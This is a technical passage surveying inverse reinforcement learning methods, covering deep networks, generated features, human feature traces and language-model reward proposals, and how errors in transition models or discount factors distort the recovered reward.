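Features can contain all the information that determines the reward and still be a poor basis for learning it. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, confirmed that GPIRL learns objectworld well from few demonstrations, then tested GPIRL and their own deep method on a new benchmark, binaryworld. Every cell of the grid is randomly red or blue, and a state's nine features give the colours of the cells in the 3 by 3 block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise.

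GPIRL struggled because blocks with similar features no longer have similar rewards. Changing one cell from red to blue can turn the best block into the worst, while two blocks with four blue cells each can differ in eight of their nine cells. If every relevance weight is 0.5, the kernel gives the first pair, with opposite rewards, a correlation of 0.78 and the second pair, with equal rewards, a correlation of 0.14. All nine cells matter equally, so changing the relative weights can't fix this. GPIRL learned correct rewards for some of the blocks it had seen and poor ones for blocks it hadn't. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) likewise found that GPIRL performed satisfactorily on the training grid but significantly worse than a layered Gaussian process on new grids.

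BNP-FIRL also did poorly. Wulfmeier and colleagues calculate that it would need 512 conjunctions, one for each possible block. Even without the blocks that have zero reward, it would need 252, and its prior strongly favours using only a handful. If the designer supplies "at least four blue cells", "at least five" and "at least six" as components, two short conjunctions express the whole reward: "at least four and not at least five" and "at least five and not at least six". But to do this, the designer must already know that the reward depends on the number of blue cells.

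## Learning features without a supplied list of components

Every method so far has started from a list of properties that a person chose. At least four other methods don't need such a list. A neural network can learn features from the raw state, a program can generate candidates by formula, a person can demonstrate a feature by moving the robot, and a language model can propose one from its general knowledge of what people care about.

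### A network in place of the weighted sum

Wulfmeier and colleagues replaced the linear reward $\Phi w$ with a neural network $g(f(s),\theta)$, where $f(s)$ describes the state and $\theta$ holds the network's weights. They trained it with the maximum entropy behaviour model. When transitions are deterministic, this model gives a trajectory $\tau$ the probability

$$P(\tau\mid r)=\frac{\exp\big(\sum_{s\in\tau}r(s)\big)}{Z(r)},$$

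where $Z(r)$ adds up the numerator over all possible trajectories.

Suppose the reward of one state $s$ rises slightly. The log of the numerator rises in proportion to the number of times $\tau$ visits $s$. The log of $Z$ rises in proportion to the number of visits the model expects on average. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to $r(s)$ is therefore the expert's visits minus the expected visits, $\mu_D(s)-\mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]$. The chain rule then gives the gradient for the network's weights:

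$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}=\sum_s\big(\mu_D(s)-\mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]\big)\,\frac{\partial g(f(s),\theta)}{\partial\theta}.$$

If transitions are random, the formula is correct only when averaged over the transitions that could have been recorded. Backpropagation, the standard way to train a network, computes the formula's last factor. If $g$ is a weighted sum, that factor is $f(s)$ and the gradient is the difference between the expert's feature expectations and the learner's, so the linear method is a special case.

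In the speeding driver example, a network can learn a feature that the linear learner lacks. Suppose the driver makes 100 decisions on a road where police are near half the time, and the learner starts with a reward of zero. The learner's expected count is 25 for each of the four combinations of speed and police. The driver's actual counts are about 37 each for "fast, no police" and "slow, police near", and about 13 for each of the other two. The differences of +12 and −12 cancel in the gradient for a weight on "fast", and likewise for "police near", so the linear learner stays at zero. Now suppose a network has a hidden unit that computes $\max(0, f+p-1)$, which is 1 only when the car is fast and police are near. The weight on this unit receives a gradient of −12, so the network starts to penalise speeding past the police. The same error signal also adjusts the weights that define the unit,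 so nobody has to supply it.

The expected visits have to come from somewhere, and this is where the transition model enters. Before each update, the algorithm solves the soft decision problem for the current reward, which gives a policy $\pi(a\mid s)=\exp(Q(s,a)-V(s))$. It then pushes the starting distribution forward one step at a time,

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[\mu(s')]=\sum_{s,a}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\mathbb{E}_t[\mu(s)],$$

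and adds up the results. Both stages use $T$. The network removes the need for hand-made conjunctions but not for a transition model, and this remained true when *Watch This* (2016) extended the method to path planning in cities with two larger architectures.

### What the network learned

In the benchmark tests, Wulfmeier and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers and demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random. In objectworld, the network matched GPIRL once it had enough demonstrations. In binaryworld, the network learned the counting rule accurately and did well on new grids, where the other methods had failed. The time a trained network takes to evaluate a state doesn't depend on how many demonstrations it learned from, whereas GPIRL slows down as it needs more inducing points.

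Both methods coped with distractors, although the network overfitted slightly more than GPIRL as the number of distractors rose.

These tests still gave the network ready-made features, such as the distance to the nearest object of each colour. A further test supplied only a map of which objects were in which cells. The network's first two layers applied 3 by 3 filters so that it could learn spatial features itself. It needed more demonstrations, but its results approached those with the ready-made features. The benchmarks compute the true reward from the ready-made features, so no learned features could have beaten them.

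The designer still chooses the architecture, which determines how far away an object can affect a cell's reward. Two layers of 3 by 3 filters let the reward depend on a 5 by 5 block around the cell. Using these filters also assumes that the states form a regular grid.

*Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also lets the algorithm choose the network architecture. Its method, NEAT-IRL, keeps a population of small networks and mutates both their connections and their weights. A network scores +1 for every demonstrated move that its policy reproduces, −1 for every move in the opposite direction and 0 for anything else. The networks output the value of a state instead of its reward, so a policy is quick to compute. But the values transfer poorly, because a state's value depends on what happens afterwards in that particular environment. On 16 by 16 grids, NEAT-IRL outperformed GPIRL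 in a soft decision problem with random transitions, while GPIRL did better in a standard problem with deterministic transitions.

### Generating candidates by formula

In many control problems the state is a list of numbers, such as angles and speeds, and a program can generate features by multiplying them. Baimukashev and colleagues used the state variables themselves and all products of two variables, including squares. With $d$ variables this gives $d+d(d+1)/2$ candidates: 9 for balancing a pendulum (three variables), 14 for balancing a pole on a cart (four) and 27 for swinging up a two-link arm (six).

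To choose among them, the researchers started from the maximum entropy model, in which

$$\log P(\tau)=w\cdot\phi(\tau)-\log Z.$$

If a feature has a large weight, its total over a trajectory should help predict the trajectory's log probability. That probability is not observed, so the method estimates it by smoothing the recorded states into a density and multiplying the densities of the states along each trajectory. It then ranks each candidate feature by how well that feature alone predicts the estimate. Maximum entropy IRL fits weights to the top candidates. At each update, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm uses a simulator to compute the policy.

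The expert trajectories, 100 or 200 per task, came from policies trained on each task's true reward. The table gives the average true return over 10 test runs, where higher is better.

| Features | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Two-link arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −467.8 | 8.4 | −500.0 |
| Random selection | −846.9 | 8.4 | −499.8 |
| Chosen by hand | −214.1 | 92.9 | −500.0 |
| All candidates | −220.8 | 114.7 | −132.3 |
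| Selected by the filter | −216.8 | 454.9 | −134.6 |
| Policy trained on the true reward | −157.0 | 500.0 | −73.5 |

The products clearly matter, since the state variables alone failed on all three tasks. The evidence for the filter is narrower, because it made a large difference to the return only for the cart and pole, where using all the candidates failed. On the other two tasks the full set did about equally well, although the selected features brought the distribution of visited states closer to the expert's. Baimukashev and colleagues say that the filter kept far fewer features than the full set, but they don't list the ones it kept. The features they picked by hand worked only on the pendulum, even after repeated trial and error.

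A weakness of the filter is that it treats common states as rewarding. Baimukashev and colleagues deliberately avoided the transition model, so their method can't tell whether the expert sought out a state or had no choice. For example, if police are near in 90% of the speeding driver's choices and successive choices are independent, the correlation with the estimated log probability is 0.83 for "police near", −0.67 for "fast" and −0.36 for "fast and police near". The filter therefore ranks "police near" first, though the driver can't influence it, and ranks the crucial conjunction last. Fitting the weights later can correct this if all three features survive the filter, but not if only two do.

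*Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* extends this approach. The candidate features include products of three variables, the density estimate accounts for consecutive pairs of states, and the filter also uses some poor trajectories labelled as improbable. The paper tests the method on four simulated walking and running robots and compares it with two adversarial methods, GAIL and AIRL, which train a network to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's and derive a reward from that network.

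| Robot | Selected products | GAIL | AIRL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,110 | 628 | 1,289 | 2,901 |
| Walker2d | 3,108 | 872 | 1,856 | 4,242 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,514 | 2,186 | 5,264 | 6,806 |
| Ant | 2,236 | −389 | −1,189 | 1,970 |

The learned rewards had between 10 and 20 weights, compared with 609 in the adversarial networks. For HalfCheetah, the learned reward is a sum of 12 products. Forward speed has the largest coefficient, and it also increases the true reward. Over 150 trajectories, the learned and true returns had a correlation of 0.78.

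A short formula is also easy to edit. When the researchers doubled the coefficient on forward speed, the robot's mean speed rose from 0.12 to 0.17, and when they halved it, the mean speed fell to 0.09. These results are only suggestive, because speeds varied widely within each condition, with standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.18.

This approach replaces the designer's list with the assumption that the reward is a low-order polynomial in the state variables. The speeding driver's reward, $f-2fp$, fits this assumption. Binaryworld's reward is positive for four blue cells, negative for five and zero otherwise, so writing it as a polynomial requires a product of all nine colours, which is far from low-order.

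### Teaching one feature at a time

A person who can't write a formula for "keep the cup away from the laptop" may still be able to demonstrate it. Bobu and colleagues had people do this with feature traces. To teach closeness to the laptop, the person places the robot's hand directly above it, where the feature is strongest, and then moves the hand away until the distance is comfortable. The feature's value only has to go from high to low along the trace, so the person doesn't need to provide numerical labels.

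A network $\phi_\psi(s)$ then learns the feature from pairs of states. The probability that state $s$ has more of the feature than state $s'$ is

$$P(s\succ s')=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\phi_\psi(s')-\phi_\psi(s)\big)}.$$

Training minimises

$$L=-\sum_{\text{ordered}}\log P(s\succ s')\;-\;\lambda\sum_{\text{equal}}\big[\log P(s\succ s')+\log P(s'\succ s)\big].$$

The first sum covers every pair of states in the same trace, with the earlier state as $s$. The second covers pairs of starting points and pairs of end points from different traces, and is smallest when the two states in each pair have the same value. Without the second sum, the network could order the states in each trace correctly but put the traces on different scales. A single trace of 31 states contains 465 ordered pairs, so even a few traces provide a lot of training data.

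The first experiment used a robot arm with seven joints and a teacher who knew the method. The six features included height above the table, distance from a laptop and distance from a person. The researchers measured the error at 10,000 positions that the arm could reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough for the table and laptop features. The hardest feature, which penalised passing over or between two objects, needed more traces, and even then the network learned only its general shape.

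Twelve people who were new to the method then taught three features in a simulator, with 10 traces per feature. Their features were significantly more accurate than untrained networks (p < 0.0001). The difference from the expert's features wasn't significant (p = 0.096), although a sample of 12 could easily miss a real difference. All participants had a technical background, and several complained about moving a three-dimensional arm with a mouse.

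Taught features help IRL only if they lead to a better reward. In the comparison described earlier, where an expert taught the robot the one feature it lacked, the final reward was more accurate than a deep IRL network's. The trajectories it produced also earned more of the true reward (p = 0.0001). The final reward was still more accurate when the novices' features replaced the expert's, even though the network still had an expert's demonstrations on the physical arm.

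The results are more mixed when the robot starts with no features. Bobu and colleagues set three tasks, in which the reward depended on one, two or three features. The deep network received 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations. The trace-based learner received up to 10 traces per feature and then only 1, 2 or 3 demonstrations. With expert traces, the trace-based learner's rewards were again more accurate overall (p < 0.0001), but the network learned the one-feature task when given enough data, and its trajectories on that task were just as good. With the novices' traces, the two methods did not differ significantly in reward accuracy. Errors in several features can add up, and the comparison also favoured the network, which again had expert data from the real arm.

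Learning from feature traces relies on the person knowing which feature is missing and being able to isolate it. This is often plausible when a robot has misread a correction, because the person presumably knows why they pushed the arm. Bobu and colleagues' system therefore requests traces when its estimate of $\beta$ falls below a threshold, which is the test for a missing feature described earlier.

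*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with a related problem, in which the robot has the feature but the demonstrator paid it little attention. The method asks for extra demonstrations aimed at the neglected features and fits a single reward to all the data. It gives each feature its own $\beta$ instead of sharing one, and sets a low $\beta$ for the neglected features in the original demonstrations. Carelessness about the laptop in those demonstrations is then no longer strong evidence that the person doesn't mind about it.

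### Asking a language model

Much of what people want from a household robot is common knowledge, and language models have learned a good deal of it from text. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces ALGAE, a method that uses the language model GPT-4o to supply missing features and ordinary maximum entropy IRL to learn their weights. Like FIRL, ALGAE alternates between the two steps.

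Each round starts by computing the best trajectory under the current reward. The language model receives this trajectory, the person's demonstration, and descriptions of the task and the surroundings. It names the feature most likely to explain the difference between the trajectory and the demonstration, then writes code that computes the feature from the raw state. IRL refits the weights with the new feature included, and if the resulting trajectory still differs too much from the demonstration, another round begins. Because IRL sets every weight, a useless feature can end up with a weight near zero.

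The simulated tests included three small mazes containing irrelevant objects, and a robot arm carrying coffee. Peng and colleagues moved either the goal or the objects and scored the learned reward on a scale where 1 is the best possible trajectory and 0 the worst. When the goal moved, ALGAE scored 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99 in the mazes, where the missing features concerned a stove, lava and water. It scored 0.90 on the arm when the missing feature was distance from a laptop. They report that ALGAE did better than several baselines. One comparison method learned directly from the full state, and another asked the language model for all the features at once without showing it a contrasting pair of trajectories.

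The stopping rule made these tests easier than real use because it compared the learned trajectory with the demonstration using the true features, which a real robot doesn't have. Peng and colleagues suggest asking a person to judge whether the two are close enough instead. The tests also used features that anybody would guess, such as avoiding lava. A demonstrator with unusual preferences would be a harder case.

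Newer work gives the language model the whole reward. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, had a language model write complete reward functions in Python after looking at expert and random trajectories. An evolutionary search then improves them. Each program $r$ gets a fitness score

$$F(r)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D_r(s)]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{other}}[\log(1-D_r(s))],\qquad D_r(s)=\frac{e^{r(s)}}{e^{r(s)}+\pi(a\mid s)},$$

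which is high when the program separates the expert's states from the others. The language model sees a program's source code together with states that it scored badly, and writes a revised version. The fittest programs survive. After several generations, the researchers train an agent on the best program, and its trajectories join the non-expert data. If the agent has found a way to earn reward without doing the task, the next generation of programs has to rule it out.

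In the experiments, the language model received no description of the environment. On four simulated robots, the researchers compared the resulting agents with GAIL, AIRL and an agent trained on the true reward. The figures are true returns averaged over five runs.

| Robot | True reward | GRACE (Qwen3-Coder-30B) | GAIL, 10 trajectories | GAIL, 200 trajectories | AIRL, 200 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
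| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,106 | 1,902 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,229 | 790 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 6,085 | 3,871 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,921 | 4,772 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GRACE beat GAIL with 10 trajectories on every robot. Against the adversarial methods with 200 trajectories, it was slightly ahead on three robots and behind on Humanoid. Its results on Walker varied widely, with a standard deviation of 600. The search averaged about 2,000 language model calls per task.

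These GAIL scores also cast doubt on the earlier comparison with selected products, in which GAIL scored 628 on Hopper and −389 on Ant with at least 100 trajectories. Sapora and colleagues obtained 1,902 and 3,871 with only 10. The two groups used different experts and set-ups, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the large gap suggests that part of the margin in the earlier table came from how the adversarial methods were run.

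Another problem with testing language models on public benchmarks is that the true reward code for these robots is available online and may have been in the training data. A program that reproduces a well-known reward may therefore be based more on memorized code than on the demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues guarded against this in a separate set of 20 maze tasks by including three that they had designed themselves, but the robot tests have no such safeguard.

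### Do learned features hold up elsewhere?

The standard objection to learning features with a network is that many different features explain the same demonstrations, and nothing makes the network choose the ones that will still work in a new situation. For example, someone who keeps a cup away from a laptop may also happen to keep it upright or move it in curves. A state that neither the expert nor the current policy visits contributes nothing to the sum in the gradient, so its reward depends entirely on how the network extrapolates.

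The robot-arm experiments support the objection. The deep network did not improve consistently with more data, and its performance depended heavily on which demonstrations it received. With 10 demonstrations, its error varied significantly more between repetitions than that of the learner with taught features (p = 0.025). Bobu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting.

In the tests by Wulfmeier and colleagues, the network's rewards did carry over to new grids, but these transfer tests were fairly easy. A random binaryworld grid of 32 by 32 cells contains roughly 86% of the 512 possible blocks, so a new grid consists mostly of blocks that also occurred in the old one. The arm, however, had to handle positions far from any in its demonstrations. The two sets of results are consistent if networks generalise well to situations like those in training and poorly to others.

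The objection also applies beyond networks. With the cart and pole, a linear reward on only 14 generated candidates failed until the filter removed some of them. Baimukashev and colleagues attribute the failure to noise or accidental correlations. Feature traces have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Joint positions and orientations were so strongly correlated in the traces that Bobu and colleagues had to train each feature on one or the other, and the person choosing between them already needed to know what kind of feature it was.

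Language models offer a way to prefer sensible explanations without that knowledge, and ALGAE's scores after the goal moved are encouraging. But Peng and colleagues' tests, like the new grids in objectworld and binaryworld, changed where things were without changing the effects of the agent's actions.

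## What an error in the transition model does to the recovered reward

Suppose an expert can take outcome A for certain or accept a gamble that gives B with probability $p$ and C otherwise. The learner knows that $R(A)=0$ and $R(C)=-1$ and has to infer $R(B)$. The expert accepts the gamble. If the expert is optimal, the gamble is worth at least as much as A, so

$$p\,R(B)-(1-p)\ge 0,\qquad\text{which means}\qquad R(B)\ge\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

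A learner that assumes $p=0.9$ infers that $R(B)$ is at least 0.11. If $p$ is really 0.5, the same choice implies that $R(B)$ is at least 1.

Suppose the learner settles on a reward of 0.2 for B. If it also plans with $p=0.9$, it values the gamble at 0.08 and accepts it, as the expert did, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the mistake. But if someone corrects the probability to 0.5 and keeps the learned reward, the gamble's value drops to −0.4 and the agent declines it. Even when outcomes are certain, the learned reward leads the agent to choose an outcome worth 0.5 over B, which is worth at least 1 to the expert.

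The opposite error makes the agent too willing to gamble. If $p$ is really 0.9 but the learner believes it is 0.5, the learner infers that $R(B)$ is at least 1, when the true value may be only 0.2. It would then accept a gamble with a 60% chance of B, valuing the gamble at 0.2 or more when a true reward of 0.2 makes it worth −0.28.

More demonstrations don't correct the error, even under a soft behaviour model. Suppose the true $R(B)$ is 2, the true $p$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 1. The gamble is worth 0.5 more than A, so the expert accepts it 62% of the time. A learner that sees this choice a million times but believes $p=0.9$ solves $0.9R(B)-0.1=0.5$ and recovers $R(B)\approx0.67$. Under that reward and the correct probability, the gamble is worth −0.17, so the agent would decline a gamble that the expert usually accepts.

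### How a constructed feature can hide the error

In the gamble, the error changed the size of a reward. When an algorithm can build features, the error can also make it infer a preference that the expert doesn't have.

In a simple example, an expert walks to a goal and receives a reward of −1 for each step. The short route takes two steps and passes through a cell next to a pit. The long route takes four steps and avoids the pit. The ground is slippery, so the expert has a 0.1 probability of falling from that cell into the pit instead of reaching the goal, and a fall adds a reward of −50. The expected total reward is $-2-0.1\times 50=-7$ for the short route and $-4$ for the long one, so the expert takes the long one.

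Now suppose the learner's transition model has no slipping. In this model nobody enters the pit by accident, so a penalty on the pit itself can't explain the detour. The learner needs a penalty above 2 on something along the short route. If "next to the pit" is among the component features, or if the algorithm can build it from tests on position, a penalty of 3 on that feature fits the demonstrations perfectly.

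None of the warning signs from earlier sections appears. In FIRL, the reward's departure from the features falls to zero as soon as the new feature exists. FIRL's check on behaviour also passes, because the check computes the optimal policy with the same faulty model. A learner restricted to the features "step taken" and "in the pit" would have failed to explain the detour, and that failure would have been a warning sign.

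The table shows the results when an agent uses the learned reward in other places. The short route has a learned cost of 5 everywhere, even if the agent now plans with the right slip probabilities, because the demonstrations did not lead the learner to penalise the pit itself.

| Setting | True cost, short | True cost, long | Learned cost, short | Learned cost, long | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
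| Original, 10% slip | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 | long, correct |
| Dry ground, no slip | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | long, wrong |
| Ice, 50% slip, longer detour | 27 | 8 | 5 | 8 | short, wrong |

On dry ground the agent wastes two steps, and on ice it falls into the pit half the time. A learner with the correct transition model would have attributed the detour to a penalty above 20 for falling in. Any such penalty leads to the right choice in all three settings.

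Adding demonstrations from dry ground, where the expert takes the short route, won't reveal the mistake if "wet ground" is also on the list of components. A penalty on "next to the pit" alone would have to be above 2 on wet ground and below 2 on dry ground, but the algorithm can build the feature "wet and next to the pit" and fit both sets of demonstrations. This feature is a better proxy for the danger, but its penalty is the same whether the chance of slipping is 1% or 50%. The recorded transitions won't reveal the mistake either, because the expert avoids the one cell where a slip matters.

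### The theorem on misspecified transition models

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proved that, under the standard behaviour models, no algorithm is guaranteed to avoid these errors when the reward may depend on the next state.

A behaviour model can be treated as a function from rewards to policies. The expert's policy is $g(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward. The learner assumes a function $f$ and, with unlimited data, finds a reward $\hat R$ for which $f(\hat R)=g(R^*)$. The model $f$ is robust to the mismatch with $g$ if every such $\hat R$ has the same optimal policies as $R^*$ in the environment of interest.

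The proof uses redistribution of reward over next states, a change that appeared in the first section among those that demonstrations can't detect. A reward $R_2$ is a redistribution of $R_1$ under the transition model $T$ if, for every state and action,

$$\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,R_1(s,a,s')=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,R_2(s,a,s').$$

Optimal, Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy agents all respond only to these averages, so redistributing reward under the model they plan with does not change their behaviour.

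The theorem states that if two behaviour models have different transition models, $T_1$ and $T_2$, and each is insensitive to redistribution under its own transition model, then the first behaviour model is not robust to the second. This holds for every environment of interest.

The first step of the proof comes from Skalse and colleagues, who showed that wherever $T_1$ and $T_2$ differ, one can change the rewards of the next states so that their average under $T_1$ stays the same and their average under $T_2$ takes any value. This is possible because two different probability distributions give two independent equations for those rewards, which can both hold at once. In the gamble, suppose that the learner no longer knows $R(C)$. The rewards $R(B)=25.1$ and $R(C)=-225.1$ average 0.08 when $p=0.9$, and so do $R(B)=-24.9$ and $R(C)=224.9$, so a learner that believes $p=0.9$ cannot distinguish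 the two pairs. When $p=0.5$, the first pair averages −100 and the second averages 100.

The environment of interest has only one transition model, so at least one of $T_1$ and $T_2$ differs from it. If the learner's model is wrong, the learner treats rewards with different optimal policies as equivalent. If the expert's model is wrong, the expert behaves identically under rewards with different optimal policies, so even a learner that knows the expert's model exactly cannot use the demonstrations to distinguish those rewards.

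### The theorem on misspecified discount factors

An error in the discount factor has similar effects to an error in the transition model, although the discount factor isn't part of that model. Suppose an expert passes up a prize worth 1 now for another that is ten steps away. The distant prize must be worth at least 1.11 if the discount factor is 0.99, and at least 2.87 if it is 0.9. A learner that assumes the expert is more impatient than it really is therefore overestimates distant prizes.

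Skalse and Abate prove the corresponding theorem with potential shaping. The terms that shaping adds cancel only if the shaping formula uses the same discount factor as the agent. Suppose the potential is $X$ in the starting state and 0 everywhere else. With a discount factor of 0.9 in the formula, leaving the state at once subtracts $X$ from the reward, while staying subtracts $0.1X$ at every step. An agent that discounts by 0.9 loses $X$ in total whether it leaves at once or stays forever, so shaping doesn't affect its choice. An agent that discounts by 0.99 loses $10X$ by staying forever but only $X$ by leaving at once. A large enough $X$ can therefore make it leave a state where it would have stayed under the original reward, and a large negative $X$ can make it stay where it would have left.

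The result holds in every environment where actions have some influence on the next state. Skalse and Abate found it surprising, because analysts often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and can rarely determine which one an expert used.

### What "not robust" means in practice

The theorems rule out a guarantee that small errors are harmless, but they don't imply that every small error ruins the reward. Skalse and Abate require exactly the same optimal policies, so a learned reward fails their test even if it leads to only one wrong action, in a state the agent almost never visits. They expect that a nearly correct transition model or discount factor would give similar policies, but their theorems don't quantify the loss.

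The transition theorem also requires rewards that can depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state, or on the state and action, redistribution can't change it. Skalse and colleagues note this requirement, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their negative results may not hold for a restricted class of rewards. For example, if only a single transition has a nonzero reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal. The rewards in FIRL, GPIRL and BNP-FIRL depend on features of the state, so the proof by redistribution doesn't apply to them. An error in the transition model can still affect these rewards, as it does in the gamble and the pit, which both use rewards of this kind.

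A reward learned with a correct transition model may still fail in an environment with different transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate show that it may also fail under a different discount factor. Changing where the agent starts does no harm if the learned reward already had the right optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining demonstrations from several environments, since a redistribution of reward that doesn't affect behaviour under one set of transition probabilities may affect it under another.

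### When a wrong discount factor helps

*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) found that a learner often imitates an expert better when it uses a discount factor below the true one, which seems to contradict the discount theorem.

Their explanation is a trade-off between two errors. Let $\gamma_0$ be the true discount factor, $\hat\gamma$ the learner's, $N$ the number of recorded state-action pairs and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy loses at most

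$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{\delta}}\;+\;\frac{\gamma_0-\hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}\,R_{\max}.$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states and $|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|$ is the number of policies that can be optimal at discount factor $\hat\gamma$. The first term measures overfitting, which grows with $\hat\gamma$ and shrinks with more data. The second is the loss from planning with too short a horizon, which is zero when $\hat\gamma=\gamma_0$. An intermediate value of $\hat\gamma$ may therefore give the smallest total.

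The bound is too loose to use for choosing a discount factor. If $\gamma_0=0.99$ and $\hat\gamma=0.9$, the second term alone allows a loss of $90R_{\max}$, and no policy can earn more than $100R_{\max}$. The explanation also assumes that few policies are possible at short horizons. Xu and colleagues say there is only one when $\hat\gamma=0$, which is true only if all the candidate rewards agree on the best immediate action in every state. If they can disagree, any policy is optimal at $\hat\gamma=0$ for some reward, such as one that is highest for the actions that policy takes.

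The experiments are better evidence than the bound. Xu and colleagues used two gridworlds (100 cells with four goals, and 225 cells with six goals) and two versions of objectworld (one with a linear reward, one with a nonlinear reward). The true discount factor was always 0.99. They ran Ng and Russell's linear program and maximum entropy IRL with a range of horizons and counted the states in which the learned policy's action differed from the expert's.

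In all four tasks, and for every amount of data, the best horizon was shorter than the true one. With few demonstrations, the number of errors typically fell as the discount factor rose, reached a minimum and then climbed steeply. For the linear program, the best discount factor was high with very little data, lower with a moderate amount and higher again with more. Xu and colleagues also tested a way to choose the discount factor without knowing the expert's full policy. They tried 20 random values on 80% of the data and kept the one that gave the fewest errors on the other 20%. Across ten random environments per task, this did almost as well as choosing with access to the expert's action in every state.

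These results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem because the theorem covers a different case. It assumes unlimited data and concerns whether the learned reward is right for an agent with the true discount factor. Xu and colleagues have limited data and use the learned reward with the same short horizon that produced it, so the errors can offset each other, as they did in the gamble.

A short horizon may even make the reward less useful in other environments. At $\hat\gamma=0$ the agent ignores the future, so the reward has to favour the expert's action directly in every state. If the expert walks ten steps to a goal, the reward would have to favour each step for its own sake. A feature-building method would then need features such as "moves towards the goal", which depend on the layout of one environment. The experiments tested the rewards only in the original environment, by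 measuring agreement with the expert.

### When the expert acts in a different environment

A transition model can be accurate for the learner and still wrong for the demonstrations. For example, an autonomous car may learn from recordings of another car with different brakes. In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) worked out how much this mismatch can reduce the performance of a maximum causal entropy learner and proposed a remedy.

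They measure the mismatch between the learner's transition model $T^L$ and the expert's $T^E$ by

$$d=\max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}\big|T^L(s'\mid s,a)-T^E(s'\mid s,a)\big|,$$

which is twice the largest amount of probability that has to move to turn one model into the other. The learner sees how often the expert visits each state and looks for a policy that produces the same visits in its own environment. Compared with a learner whose expert acted in the learner's environment, it loses at most

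$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,d.$$

If the learner first builds a simulator of the expert's environment and then matches the expert's behaviour inside it, the same bound gives an accuracy that is sufficient for the simulator, but the requirement is strict. When rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the simulator misplaces 5% of the probability ($d=0.1$), the bound is 9 at a discount factor of 0.9, where the returns of two policies can differ by at most 20. At 0.99, the bound is 990 but the returns can differ by at most 200, so the bound gives no information.

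A small example shows where the loss comes from. From the starting state, action 1 leads to a good state with a reward of 1 at every later step, and action 2 leads to a bad state with a reward of −1 at every later step. In the expert's environment, action 1 fails 10% of the time and leads to the bad state instead, but in the learner's environment it never fails. The expert always takes action 1 and still ends up in the bad state in 10% of the recordings. To match those visits, the learner has to take action 2 in 10% of its runs.

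At a discount factor of 0.9, this reduces the return by 1.8 out of an attainable 9. The learner also recovers the wrong reward because it interprets accidents as a weak preference. It puts the rewards of the two end states only 0.24 apart, when they are really 2 apart. Viano and colleagues offer the example as proof that their bound is tight. The loss grows in proportion to $d$, but at this discount factor it is only a tenth of the bound, so the example doesn't show how fast the worst loss grows for patient agents.

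In some cases no policy can match the expert's visits. Viano and colleagues test for this by checking whether a set of linear equations has a solution. Passing the test is necessary for a match but not sufficient, because the solution doesn't have to consist of valid probabilities. For example, if we swap the two environments, so that action 1 always works for the expert and fails 10% of the time for the learner, the equations have a solution, but it assigns "probabilities" of 1.11 to action 1 and −0.11 to action 2.

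### Training against an opponent

Viano and colleagues' remedy adds an imaginary opponent during training. At each step, the opponent takes control with probability $1-\alpha$ and makes the move that is worst for the learner. The algorithm updates the reward as in ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL, except that it compares the expert's visits with those the learner and opponent produce together. After each update, it recomputes both players' best policies. After training, the learner acts without the opponent.

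In the example, an opponent that takes control 10% of the time accounts for all the visits to the bad state, so the learner can choose action 1 every time and the loss disappears. This requires setting $1-\alpha$ to $d/2$, which means knowing roughly how large the mismatch is. Viano and colleagues' general bound is looser for the robust method than for the ordinary one, so the support for the robust method comes from the example and the experiments.

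The main experiments used four gridworlds, with a separate reward weight for each cell, and a version of objectworld in which a neural network represented the reward. Moves sometimes failed and put the agent in a random cell, at a rate of 0 to 20% for the expert and 0 to 10% for the learner. As the expert's environment became noisier than the learner's, the ordinary method's return fell steadily, while the robust method's return stayed close to that of a policy computed from the true reward. When the expert's environment had little noise, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse because its precautions were unnecessary. The robust method also outperformed an ordinary method in a continuous gridworld.

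The main comparison shows the robust method at the best of four opponent strengths, which a user who doesn't know the true reward couldn't pick this way. Viano and colleagues recommend setting the strength from a rough estimate of the expert's dynamics. Performance declines much as it does for the ordinary method if the opponent is too weak, but only slightly if it is too strong. The grid tests also varied only the amount of random noise, which an interfering opponent can imitate fairly well. A systematic difference, such as a car that always pulls to the left, may be harder to handle. The scores measure the learned policy's return, so they don't show whether the recovered reward would be right in a third environment.

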